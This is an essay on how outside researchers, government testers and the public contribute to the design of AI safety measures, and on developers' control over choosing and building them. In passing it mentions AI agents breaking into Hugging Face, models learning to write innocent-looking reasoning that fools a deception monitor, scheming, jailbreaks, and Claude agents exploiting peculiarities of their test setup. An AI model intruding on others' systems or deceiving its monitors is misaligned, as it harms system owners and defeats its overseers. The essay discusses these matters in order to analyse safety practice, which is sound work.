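# Outside input and insider control in designing AI safety measures

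## Insiders, outsiders and the design of AI safety measures

A safety measure for an AI system is any step that makes the system less likely to cause harm. Anyone can propose one, including university researchers, civil servants, rival companies and members of the public. Only the people who build the system can put the measure in place, because only they can change the model, the software around it and the terms of its release. The question is how much outsiders should shape these measures and how much control the builders should keep over the decision.

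The question of outside input became urgent in 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no check of a finished model could have caught the incident. In September several AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed the pledge in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that it might achieve little without proper access and resources.

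### What counts as a safety measure

Developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models, use many safety measures at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, catalogues the common ones in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

In supervised fine-tuning, staff collect examples of the behavior they want, such as a model declining to explain how to make a bomb, and train the model further until its answers resemble the examples. This changes how the model behaves but leaves its underlying knowledge intact, and later training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the change.

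Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check individual messages and stop the harmful ones. Anthropic's researchers wrote rules for what the main model may and may not produce, generated artificial examples from those rules, and trained separate models on the examples to score the main model's inputs and outputs. Human testers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on almost any subject. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the classifiers withstood these attempts.

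Developers use monitors to check a model's behavior over longer periods for signs of trouble. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI set up a monitor that searched o1's reasoning for deception. Such a monitor can miss deception because a model may learn during training to write innocent-looking reasoning while it does something else.

A release rule sets the conditions under which a developer may release a model to users. Typically the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and commits to extra protections if a model has it. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum described in *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers may pause release, or even further development, until those protections are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety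 Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, which share this structure of thresholds and matching protections.

The Forum uses the term "mitigation", and its catalogue covers only protections built into the model or the system around it. "Safety measure" is broader and includes, for example, a rule about who must approve a release. The difference matters because outsiders can see some measures far better than others. Anyone can read a published release rule and find its flaws, but a monitor that runs on a model's private reasoning may be invisible outside the company.

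### Who is an insider

An insider works for the developer and can change the system or its safety measures. An outsider is anyone without that power, which strictly includes the developer's own accountant. A biologist may know more about pathogens than the developer's whole staff and still be an outsider.

The best-known outside testers are two private organisations and two government bodies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work for the US government. OpenAI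 named all four among its outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which it answered using the government bodies' former name, AI Safety Institute.

Some people, most often contractors, don't fit clearly into either category. A contractor who writes monitoring code to the developer's specifications is effectively an insider, while one brought in to attack the finished product is an outsider. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work with employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* noted that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. Evaluators who can inspect everything but change nothing are still outsiders, but in this case their employer has money at stake. Researchers at Goodfire,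 one of four groups that OpenAI admitted in November, are even closer to being insiders. They help debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Former staff have the opposite difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, knows from experience how such a company runs, but he can no longer change anything there and his knowledge is becoming outdated. Government testers may see a model before the public does, and ministers may listen to them, but the testers cannot change the model either. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met those whose work they check.

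### Five steps, and how far outsiders can go in each

Suppose a developer trains a model on many computer tasks and rewards good results. An outside researcher fears that the model might reach other people's systems over the internet, and suggests that the developer cut off network access during training. The suggestion is reasonable, since the Frontier Model Forum lists contained environments with limited network access among the usual controls. But some of the tasks need the web. The model may have to look up current documentation or download software, and without a connection it will fail those tasks or learn the wrong lesson from them. The developer's engineers know which tasks these are, or can find out, but the researcher doesn't know.

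Designing an AI safety measure takes five steps. Someone proposes it, someone chooses it over the alternatives, someone builds it, someone tests whether it works, and someone is accountable for the result.

A researcher can propose a safety measure without inside access, by reasoning from published papers, past accidents, or the way other industries isolate dangerous equipment. Being an outsider can even help, since outside specialists bring habits of thought that AI researchers lack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) mentions biosecurity experts who notice subtle dangers in biological uses, and professional hackers who can judge whether a model's skills would matter in a real attack. But outsiders cannot easily make a proposal specific. They can suggest limiting network access, for example, but would struggle to list the sites that each group of tasks may contact.

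Choosing between safety measures is harder for outsiders than for the developer. Outsiders can argue publicly for one measure over another, and officials can force a choice by law, but the value of any measure depends on which others are in place. The Forum points out in its catalogue that a model with better-trained behaviour may need fewer restrictions on access. Someone who cannot see the existing protections cannot tell whether a network limit would close a gap or duplicate one of them. Only the developer knows how many training tasks it would lose and how many weeks its engineers would spend on the change.

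Insiders build almost all AI safety measures. One example is a linear probe, a simple detector that picks up patterns in a model's internal calculations. Engineers need access to those calculations to make one, and they generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. Open-weight models are a partial exception. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learnt, outsiders can build filters and monitors for their own copies and test ideas on them. They still have no access to the copy that the developer trains and runs.

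The table lists what outside testers need for each kind of test, mostly following the Forum's report on third-party assessments. The first row is the baseline of an ordinary user.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What they need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public attack | Try to get past the safeguards of a released model | An ordinary account |
| Adversarial testing | Attack the safeguards with a determined opponent's methods, before or after release | A model with realistic safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, the rules on permitted content |
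| Open-ended assessment | Look for dangerous abilities or conduct with methods of their own | A representative version of the model, sometimes one with limited safety training |
| Replication | Run the developer's tests again | A nearly identical model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules |
| Methodology review | Judge whether the tests measure what the developer claims | Test designs and statistical methods, but no model |
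| Holistic review | Judge the reasoning from test results to the decision to release | Risk analyses, test evidence, the thresholds for the decision |

In practice the developer decides how much access outside evaluators get. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a second version labelled "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Time is also a form of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to a disclosure cited by NPR. The voluntary standard SecureBio was reporting against lists twenty or more business days as often necessary.

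Even generous access to a finished model does not show a tester what happened during its development. Apollo Research also stresses that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. The network limit is a measure of this sort. A tester who receives the model just before release can probe it for weeks and still need the training logs to learn which websites it contacted in training. Given these limits, it is unsurprising that the journalist Kumari found in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

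Answering for a safety measure means explaining it, repairing it when it fails, and bearing the consequences. The explanation might be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders can demand an explanation and answer for the quality of their own advice, but they cannot carry out the repair. The legal consequences can fall on the developer, as when California took OpenAI to court in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, ITPro reported.

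### The tradeoff between wide search and tight control

Inviting more proposals from outsiders widens the search for safety measures. People from other fields will think of hazards and remedies that never came up in the developer's meetings, and when several of them independently raise the same worry, that is a reason to take it seriously. If outsiders can propose safety measures but not build them, a developer might seem to lose nothing by inviting as many proposals as possible.

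Past some point, each extra proposal takes the builders' time away from safety work already under way. A hundred people could each suggest a way of limiting the network during training, and most of the suggestions would sound reasonable to anyone who did not know the tasks. Sorting them takes engineers who do know the tasks, and those engineers also have to build the chosen design and keep the existing safeguards working.

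It can also become unclear who is responsible for a failure. Suppose an outside panel recommends cutting the model off completely and the developer accepts. The engineers find that some tasks no longer run, so they open a few exceptions, and the model gets into a stranger's server through one of them. The engineers and the panel can then blame each other, the engineers because the design was never workable and the panel because the engineers departed from it. Both would have a point, and the server's owner would find nobody willing to accept the fault.

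Tight insider control avoids that confusion because the engineer who knows which tasks need the web decides on the exceptions, monitors them and answers for them. But this engineer may sincerely and wrongly believe that the approved sites offer no route to anything else. His colleagues may agree with him because they have read the same internal documents, hold shares in the same company and joined it with similar optimism. In such a group, a mistaken belief can last a long time without anyone acting in bad faith.

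Developers concede much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue of measures credits internal safety teams with institutional knowledge but warns of blind spots from organisational biases. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for bringing in outside testers. These admissions carry some weight because they go against the companies' interest in avoiding outside scrutiny. The Forum also holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it, a position that calls for more caution because it suits its members better. Still, the access that each kind of test requires supports this position, because developers control most of what an outsider would need to take over the work.

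Outsiders have blind spots too, and insiders are often best placed to correct them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, explained why outside researchers need to interview a company's employees: "They tell you what you're missing." In the invented case, the researcher would learn why a complete cut-off is impractical by spending an hour with the engineer who runs the training tasks. The researcher might also ask why a particular task has web access at all, and the engineer might not have a good answer.

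## Asking outsiders for proposals

The simplest argument for asking many people is that more proposals make it more likely that at least one will work. If each outside proposal has a 1 percent chance of solving a safety problem that a developer's own staff could not solve, ten proposals give roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 63 percent. If each of *n* proposals succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs only one good idea, so the only drawback of the bad ones is the time it takes to read them.

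The formula assumes that proposals succeed or fail independently, so their variety matters as much as their number. A hundred engineers with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, so they may be little more useful than a handful of them, and ten people from different fields may do better. The formula also assumes that someone will recognise the good proposal, which is hard for builders with little time.

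### Which kinds of openness help

Outsiders can't suggest much about a system they know nothing about, so a developer that wants good proposals has to decide how much to disclose. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between openness about a developer's science and source code, its data, its safety techniques, what its systems can do, and its goals and plans. He assesses these separately because he expects them to have different effects.

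Bostrom's main worry about open science and code is that they would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. He imagines a team whose AI is finished except for a way to control it, which will take six months to design, build and test. In a close race, a team that takes those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one. The same pressure discourages any precaution that weakens the system. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of its rivals could use it without falling behind.

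In his analysis, openness about capabilities has mixed effects. If governments and the public knew what AI could do and what was coming, they could prepare better, and people could direct more money to controlling the risks. But the same information might lead competitors to speed up.

Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. A rival that copies a better method of control becomes safer without necessarily developing AI faster.

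This does not yet explain why outsiders should help with the work. Bostrom points out that secrecy keeps outside experts from making AI more powerful as well as from making it safer, so letting them in might speed up both. His case therefore depends on safety gaining more than performance does, and he gives two reasons to expect this.

One reason is that people can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. A developer soon finds out that its model cannot write a working program, but an unsafe model may behave well for a long time. Optimism can therefore distort judgements of safety more, and outsiders who don't share it can correct them. Bostrom's other reason is that outside researchers and their funders may put a larger share of their effort into safety than the developer would. Safety benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to produce it, whereas better performance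 mainly rewards the developer. Bostrom adds that this can work in reverse for an exceptionally conscientious developer, because less scrupulous outsiders would dilute its efforts.

He favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and scrutinise its plans and goals without necessarily seeing its code. He calls the analysis tentative, and it relies on reasoning about incentives, with little data. The hardest condition to meet in practice is that safety information should not reveal too much else. Someone who wants to improve a monitor of a model's written reasoning needs examples of that reasoning, and a competitor could use the same examples to train its own model. Limiting network access during training is an easier case, because a developer can explain which kinds of task need the web without publishing its training methods. How far partial openness can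 go therefore depends on the safety measure.

### The case for publishing everything

Five years before Bostrom wrote, Goertzel and Pitt defended much fuller openness in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They had a stake in the answer because they were working on OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. But they said plainly that their preference was intuitive and that there were good arguments on the other side.

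Goertzel and Pitt appealed to the open-source software maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program, someone will find each fault easy to spot. They argued that closed projects rarely get criticism of this quality, and that outside theorists cannot find the flaws in a design they have never seen. They also doubted that secrecy protects reliably, since a secret project's leaders may go astray, a stronger party may seize it, or a member may defect for money or power.

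The maxim suits conventional software better than today's AI models. A programmer can often trace a fault to particular lines of code, but most of a modern model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and people learn very little by reading them. Publishing the weights lets many more people test the model. Like people who send flaw reports to companies, they may discover that it fails in some situation, but they may not be able to tell why.

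Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that a terrorist group could copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. They argued that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists make little use of it, because people who join such groups can seldom turn research into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this gives. This protection also depends on the work remaining difficult, and capable AI could make the work easier.

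Careless builders are a more serious problem for their view than terrorists are, because a careless builder may be highly skilled and mean no harm. Bostrom expects that a large enough pool of developers near the front would include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. As with the hundred proposals, if each of a hundred developers independently has a 1 percent chance of being reckless, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. A developer can discard bad proposals, but the rest of the world has no such way to reject a reckless developer, so the advantages of having many people propose safety measures don't extend to having many people build the most powerful systems.

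### Publishing the problem and keeping the system private

Broadcast search lets the owner of a problem get many proposals without handing over the system. The owner publishes a description of the problem to strangers, usually with a reward, and anyone who thinks they can solve it may try. The owner still decides which solution to use and how.

In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, the management scholars Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied contests in which large companies posted scientific problems from their own laboratories. Outside scientists chose which problems to attempt, and judges assessed the submissions without knowing who had sent them. Most of the problems remained unsolved, but scientists were more likely to produce a winning solution when their expertise was further from the problem's field. A plausible explanation is that specialists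 had already tried their field's usual methods, while a scientist from another field knew a method they had never considered.

A developer might publish a description of the network problem from the previous section, explaining that models in training need current software documentation but must not be able to contact anyone else's computers. An archivist might suggest keeping a copy of the relevant websites inside the company and letting the models read only the copy. Unlike the researcher who proposed cutting off network access, the archivist would know from the description that some tasks need the web. The developer's engineers would still have to check which pages the tasks need and how quickly the copy becomes outdated.

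But the contests are an imperfect guide to AI safety. A company that asks for a way to make a certain chemical can try the winning recipe in its laboratory. Nobody can verify a safety measure so quickly, because a model may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Publishing the problem can also do harm. A company that posts a chemistry problem may show competitors what it is working on, but a developer that describes an unsolved weakness in its safeguards also informs anyone who wants to exploit it.

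### The UK's open call for alignment research

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international call for such research with more than £15 million in initial funding.

The call for proposals in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* resembled broadcast search in that it described problems and invited strangers to work on them. The problems were how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The call was open to people only beginning to explore the subject, on the grounds that the solution would need experts who might never have thought about it.

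The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the closing date and the first results. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full applications, and 60 projects received grants.

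By the time of the awards in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were also among the backers. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants had no winning project.

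Some winners do bring ideas from distant fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape people's incentives, and their team will apply those tools to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget, an option that designers of human institutions don't have. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether this helps researchers steer training towards safer results.

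LawZero, a nonprofit that also won a grant, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero's founder is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the AI Security Institute lists among the Alignment Project's own expert advisers, so the institute did not need an open call to hear of him.

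The number of applications shows that many researchers will work on AI safety if offered money and a clear question, but not that newcomers had better ideas than established alignment researchers. Jeppesen and Lakhani could compare winners with losers by their distance from the problem, whereas AISI's announcement gives only totals and a few examples. AISI also considered the team's ability, which the contests' anonymous judging ruled out. This is sensible when a grant pays for future research, but it probably favours people with a record in the field.

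The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them by their effect on AI systems. They range from £50,000 to £1 million, and winners can also get computing resources and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. Some of the funders are AI developers, which should help the results reach people who can build them into a system, but paying for the research does not oblige those companies to use it.

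The AI Security Institute (AISI) may also stop asking outsiders for proposals for a while. It said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Asking the public how models should behave

A company that consults the public on a model's behaviour wants to know what many people would accept. No test can settle whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on a disputed political question, whereas an engineer responding to a technical call can test whether a monitor catches deception. Voters will usually reject an odd suggestion that only one person makes, even though such a suggestion may win a scientific contest.

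Anthropic made an early attempt with Collective Constitutional AI. The company trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a broad sample of Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and to add their own. Researchers removed duplicates, combined the widely supported statements into a constitution, and trained a model on it. For comparison, they trained a similar model on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

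The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in tests of social stereotypes. Anthropic's researchers decided how to edit and combine what the public had written. The resulting model was an experiment, but the company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its released models.

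OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants living in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty invented chatbot requests, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They also explained their choices, scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer, and wrote their own.

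The researchers then had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than the Spec.

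OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested which changes brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as the participants' wish for a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, one person could not read all the responses if there were many more participants.

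OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered dangers that no participant could have seen in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation under a more permissive rule. OpenAI also acknowledged that participants didn't, for example, have to weigh children's safety when they judged sexual content. These are fair reasons for insiders to decide. But the researchers never asked the participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

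The public also had least influence over the rules that matter most for safety. OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Model Spec's order of authority. The strictest rules, which neither users nor outside software companies can override, include those against helping to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes since the first version came from various kinds of public feedback. It also says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that representatives of several departments approve the final text. Unlike employees, survey participants supply opinions that someone else may use to draft a change.

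In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further study of the same group's responses that concentrated on the reasons behind people's preferences. The cleaned data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, some ready-made and others written by participants. Nobody rated a criterion that another participant had written, so a good but unusual suggestion had no chance to win support.

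The researchers also made a shorter list, with at most four compatible and highly rated criteria for each request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full list was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it should give the relevant Islamic context. The short list contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the group's dominant views. It is easier to apply, but it loses much of the variety that the survey collected.

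To test whether the criteria captured what people wanted, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Scores based on the criteria were a rather poor guide to individual preferences. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores were a fair guide to the group's combined ranking, which they matched in about three-quarters of comparisons.

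The researchers warn that higher scores do not necessarily mean a safer model, because some of the public's criteria may conflict with safety. Encouragingly, of the five versions of GPT-5 and its successor that they evaluated, the one that scored lowest was an internal version that complied more often with potentially harmful requests. OpenAI released the data so that others could study disagreements about how models should behave.

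Anthropic's experiment came closer than OpenAI's to showing how outside proposals affect a system, because Anthropic trained two models on different constitutions and compared them. But it compared only their bias and general ability. To learn whether outside proposals make AI safer in the sense relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, a developer would have to compare a safety measure suggested by outsiders with the best one its own staff could design for the same money and time. For instance, it could train models under each measure and count how often they tried to reach computers they had no permission to use.

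## Choosing among outside proposals

Someone inside a company has to decide that an outsider's safety measure is worth testing before the company can compare it with its own. An open call can bring in hundreds of proposals within weeks, but the company's engineers have no more time than before, so each proposal gets less attention.

Good and bad proposals can look alike at first. Suppose an outsider suggests that models in training should contact only a list of approved websites. An engineer can read the idea in two minutes, but to judge it she has to find out which sites the tasks use, whether any of those sites would let a model post messages or run code, and how many tasks would fail without the sites left off the list. If she has only two minutes, she will probably judge the idea by whether it resembles something that has worked before.

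### Crowding favours familiar ideas

Companies in many industries have had this problem with their suggestion schemes. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, the management scholars Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) examined how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders, about 114 each. They distinguished content, structural and personal distance between a suggestion and the organisation. Each independently made the organisation less likely to pay attention to the suggestion, and the effects were stronger when many suggestions competed for attention.

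Piezunka offered an explanation in INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*. People who return from holiday to a full inbox tend to answer the easy messages first. Many organisations also press their staff to act on a fixed share of the suggestions they receive, and the quickest way to meet the quota is to pick small changes that everyone understands. He recommends aiming for a hundred ideas from very different people rather than ten thousand from whoever turns up.

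An organisation may sometimes be right to prefer suggestions that it knows how to carry out, so the neglected suggestions were not necessarily better. But a developer that wanted only familiar ideas could have asked its own staff. In the broadcast searches described earlier, outsiders from distant fields were the most likely to win, and reviewers with many proposals to read would tend to pass over these outsiders' ideas.

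The effect can also build over time. Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) argue that contributors study an organisation's past choices to work out what it wants, and that those whose ideas don't fit tend to stop submitting. A developer that chose only familiar safety measures in one round might therefore get a narrower set of proposals in the next, and conclude that outsiders had little new to offer.

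### How experts score novel research

Reviewers with enough time may still mark down unusual ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for new ideas about diseases of the hormone system and received 150 short proposals. The experimenters recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought of it.

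The 2,130 scores varied widely. Differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation, and differences between evaluators, some of whom were more generous, explained 19 percent.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones, and because evaluators were assigned at random, closeness probably caused the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's problems. A developer's engineers are the closest specialists to any proposal about their own system, so they may criticize it severely and often correctly. But a proposal that happens to go to a specialist would be at a disadvantage against one that goes to a generalist. When the experimenters re-ranked the proposals using only the closest expert's score for each, the average proposal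 moved by about 32 places out of 150.

To measure novelty, the experimenters had a librarian assign standard medical keywords to each proposal, then counted the keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth scored markedly lower than the rest.

The evidence about novelty is weaker than that about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. The novelty estimate comes from 689 scores of proposals by the school's own researchers, for whom the experimenters could control for publication records and other differences. The experimenters acknowledge that very novel research may in fact have worse prospects on average.

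If the low scores are a mistake, adding reviewers won't correct it, because averaging scores doesn't remove an error that all the reviewers share. A developer also couldn't find the undervalued proposals by looking for those its reviewers disagree about, since the evaluators disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others. Boudreau and colleagues suggest warning reviewers about the problem and giving them an objective measure of each proposal's novelty alongside the scores.

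### How many proposals to review

Fixed review time limits the value of more proposals. In an invented example, a developer's engineers have 100 hours to choose one safety measure and divide the time equally among *N* proposals, so each gets *h* = 100/*N* hours.

Suppose the proposals' true quality follows a standard normal distribution, or bell curve. The average proposal has a quality of 0, about one in six is better than 1, and about one in 44 is better than 2. If the engineers could see true quality, more proposals would always help. The best of 10 would average 1.54, the best of 25 would average 1.97, and the best of 100 would average 2.51. These averages are E[max of *N*], the expected maximum of *N* draws from the bell curve.

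But the engineers see only a score, which is the true quality plus a random error. Let the error have a variance of 3/*h*, so that quadrupling the hours halves the typical error. The number 3 is arbitrary but plausible, because with one hour per proposal, true quality accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, close to the 26 percent that proposals explained in the medical school's competition.

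Quality has a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 3/*h*. The top score is therefore E[max of *N*] × √(1 + 3/*h*) on average. Only part of a high score reflects quality, because the top proposal has usually been lucky as well. On average that part is 1/(1 + 3/*h*), or *h*/(*h* + 3). Multiplying the top score by this fraction gives the expected quality of the proposal that the engineers choose:

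E[max of *N*] × √(*h*/(*h* + 3))

| Proposals | Hours on each | Average quality of the best proposal | Average top score | Average quality of the chosen proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.97 | 2.60 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.51 | 5.02 | 1.25 |

Increasing the number of proposals from 10 to 25 improves the result, because having more options outweighs reviewing each one more hastily. With 100 proposals, the result is worse than with 10. Engineers who received 100 would do better to pick 25 at random and discard the rest unread.

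The top score also becomes more misleading. With 100 proposals, the winner scores 5.02 on average but has a quality of only 1.25. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The engineers can do much better by screening the proposals first. If they spend half an hour on each of the 100, keep the ten with the highest scores, and spend five hours on each of those, they still use 100 hours. Choosing by the combined evidence from both reviews gives an average quality of about 1.8. The half-hour reviews are poor but good enough to remove many weak proposals, so the engineers can spend their remaining time on more promising ones. The Alignment Project's staff used this approach when they drew up a shortlist for the expert reviewers.

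The benefit of screening depends on the quick reviewers' mistakes being random. If hurried engineers systematically reject unfamiliar ideas, as the evidence from suggestion schemes indicates, the best unusual proposals won't reach the longer review. One precaution would be to reserve two or three of the ten places for proposals that look strange but have no obvious flaw.

Some screening questions are quick and reliable, at least for insiders. In the network example, an engineer can ask which training tasks a proposal would break. She can reject a complete cut-off in ten minutes, while the archivist's suggestion would pass even if it looked odd. If the developer published the question with its call for proposals, some outsiders would drop unworkable ideas before submitting them.

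### From a winning idea to a usable one

A proposal can win a fair contest and still be of little use to the company that ran it. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Thousands of teams entered. Netflix could score every entry automatically by comparing the predictions with real ratings, so judging took almost none of its engineers' time.

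After a year, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.43 percent. It had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, and it gave Netflix the code. As the Netflix engineer Amatriain recounts in *Big & Personal* (2013), the company took only the two best algorithms. Its engineers had to rework them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to adapt as customers added new ones. Netflix then put both into service and was still using them in 2013.

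The team that won the $1 million two years later had blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods but judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then, customers were also streaming films, and Netflix had moved from predicting ratings to choosing and arranging everything on the screen, using information such as what people played and searched for. Amatriain describes the rating score as a proxy that was easier to measure than good recommendations.

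Netflix still got good value for its money, because the two algorithms came from outside and worked. But insiders had to find the useful part of a complicated entry, rebuild it and decide when further accuracy was no longer worth the effort.

A contest for the network problem could end the same way. Suppose a developer scores each entry by how often a test model contacts a forbidden computer, and the winner combines the archivist's stored copy of the web with forty filters that each catch a few more attempts. The developer's engineers would have to keep all forty running fast enough to keep up with training and adjust them whenever the tasks changed. They might adopt the stored copy, rebuild it to serve thousands of training runs at once, and leave out most of the filters. By then the developer might be training models to book flights, which requires live websites rather than a stored copy.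 A developer can make the winning entry more usable by scoring cost, speed and upkeep as well as safety, but it cannot tell contestants about needs it hasn't foreseen.

Anthropic had a similar experience with proposals from AI. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Methods were judged by how much of the performance gap between the two models they recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days by refining methods from earlier research. The copies of Claude recovered 97 percent after five further days. Anthropic then tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea there, so the result may reveal little about the others, but it warned that such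 agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

### When AI writes the proposals

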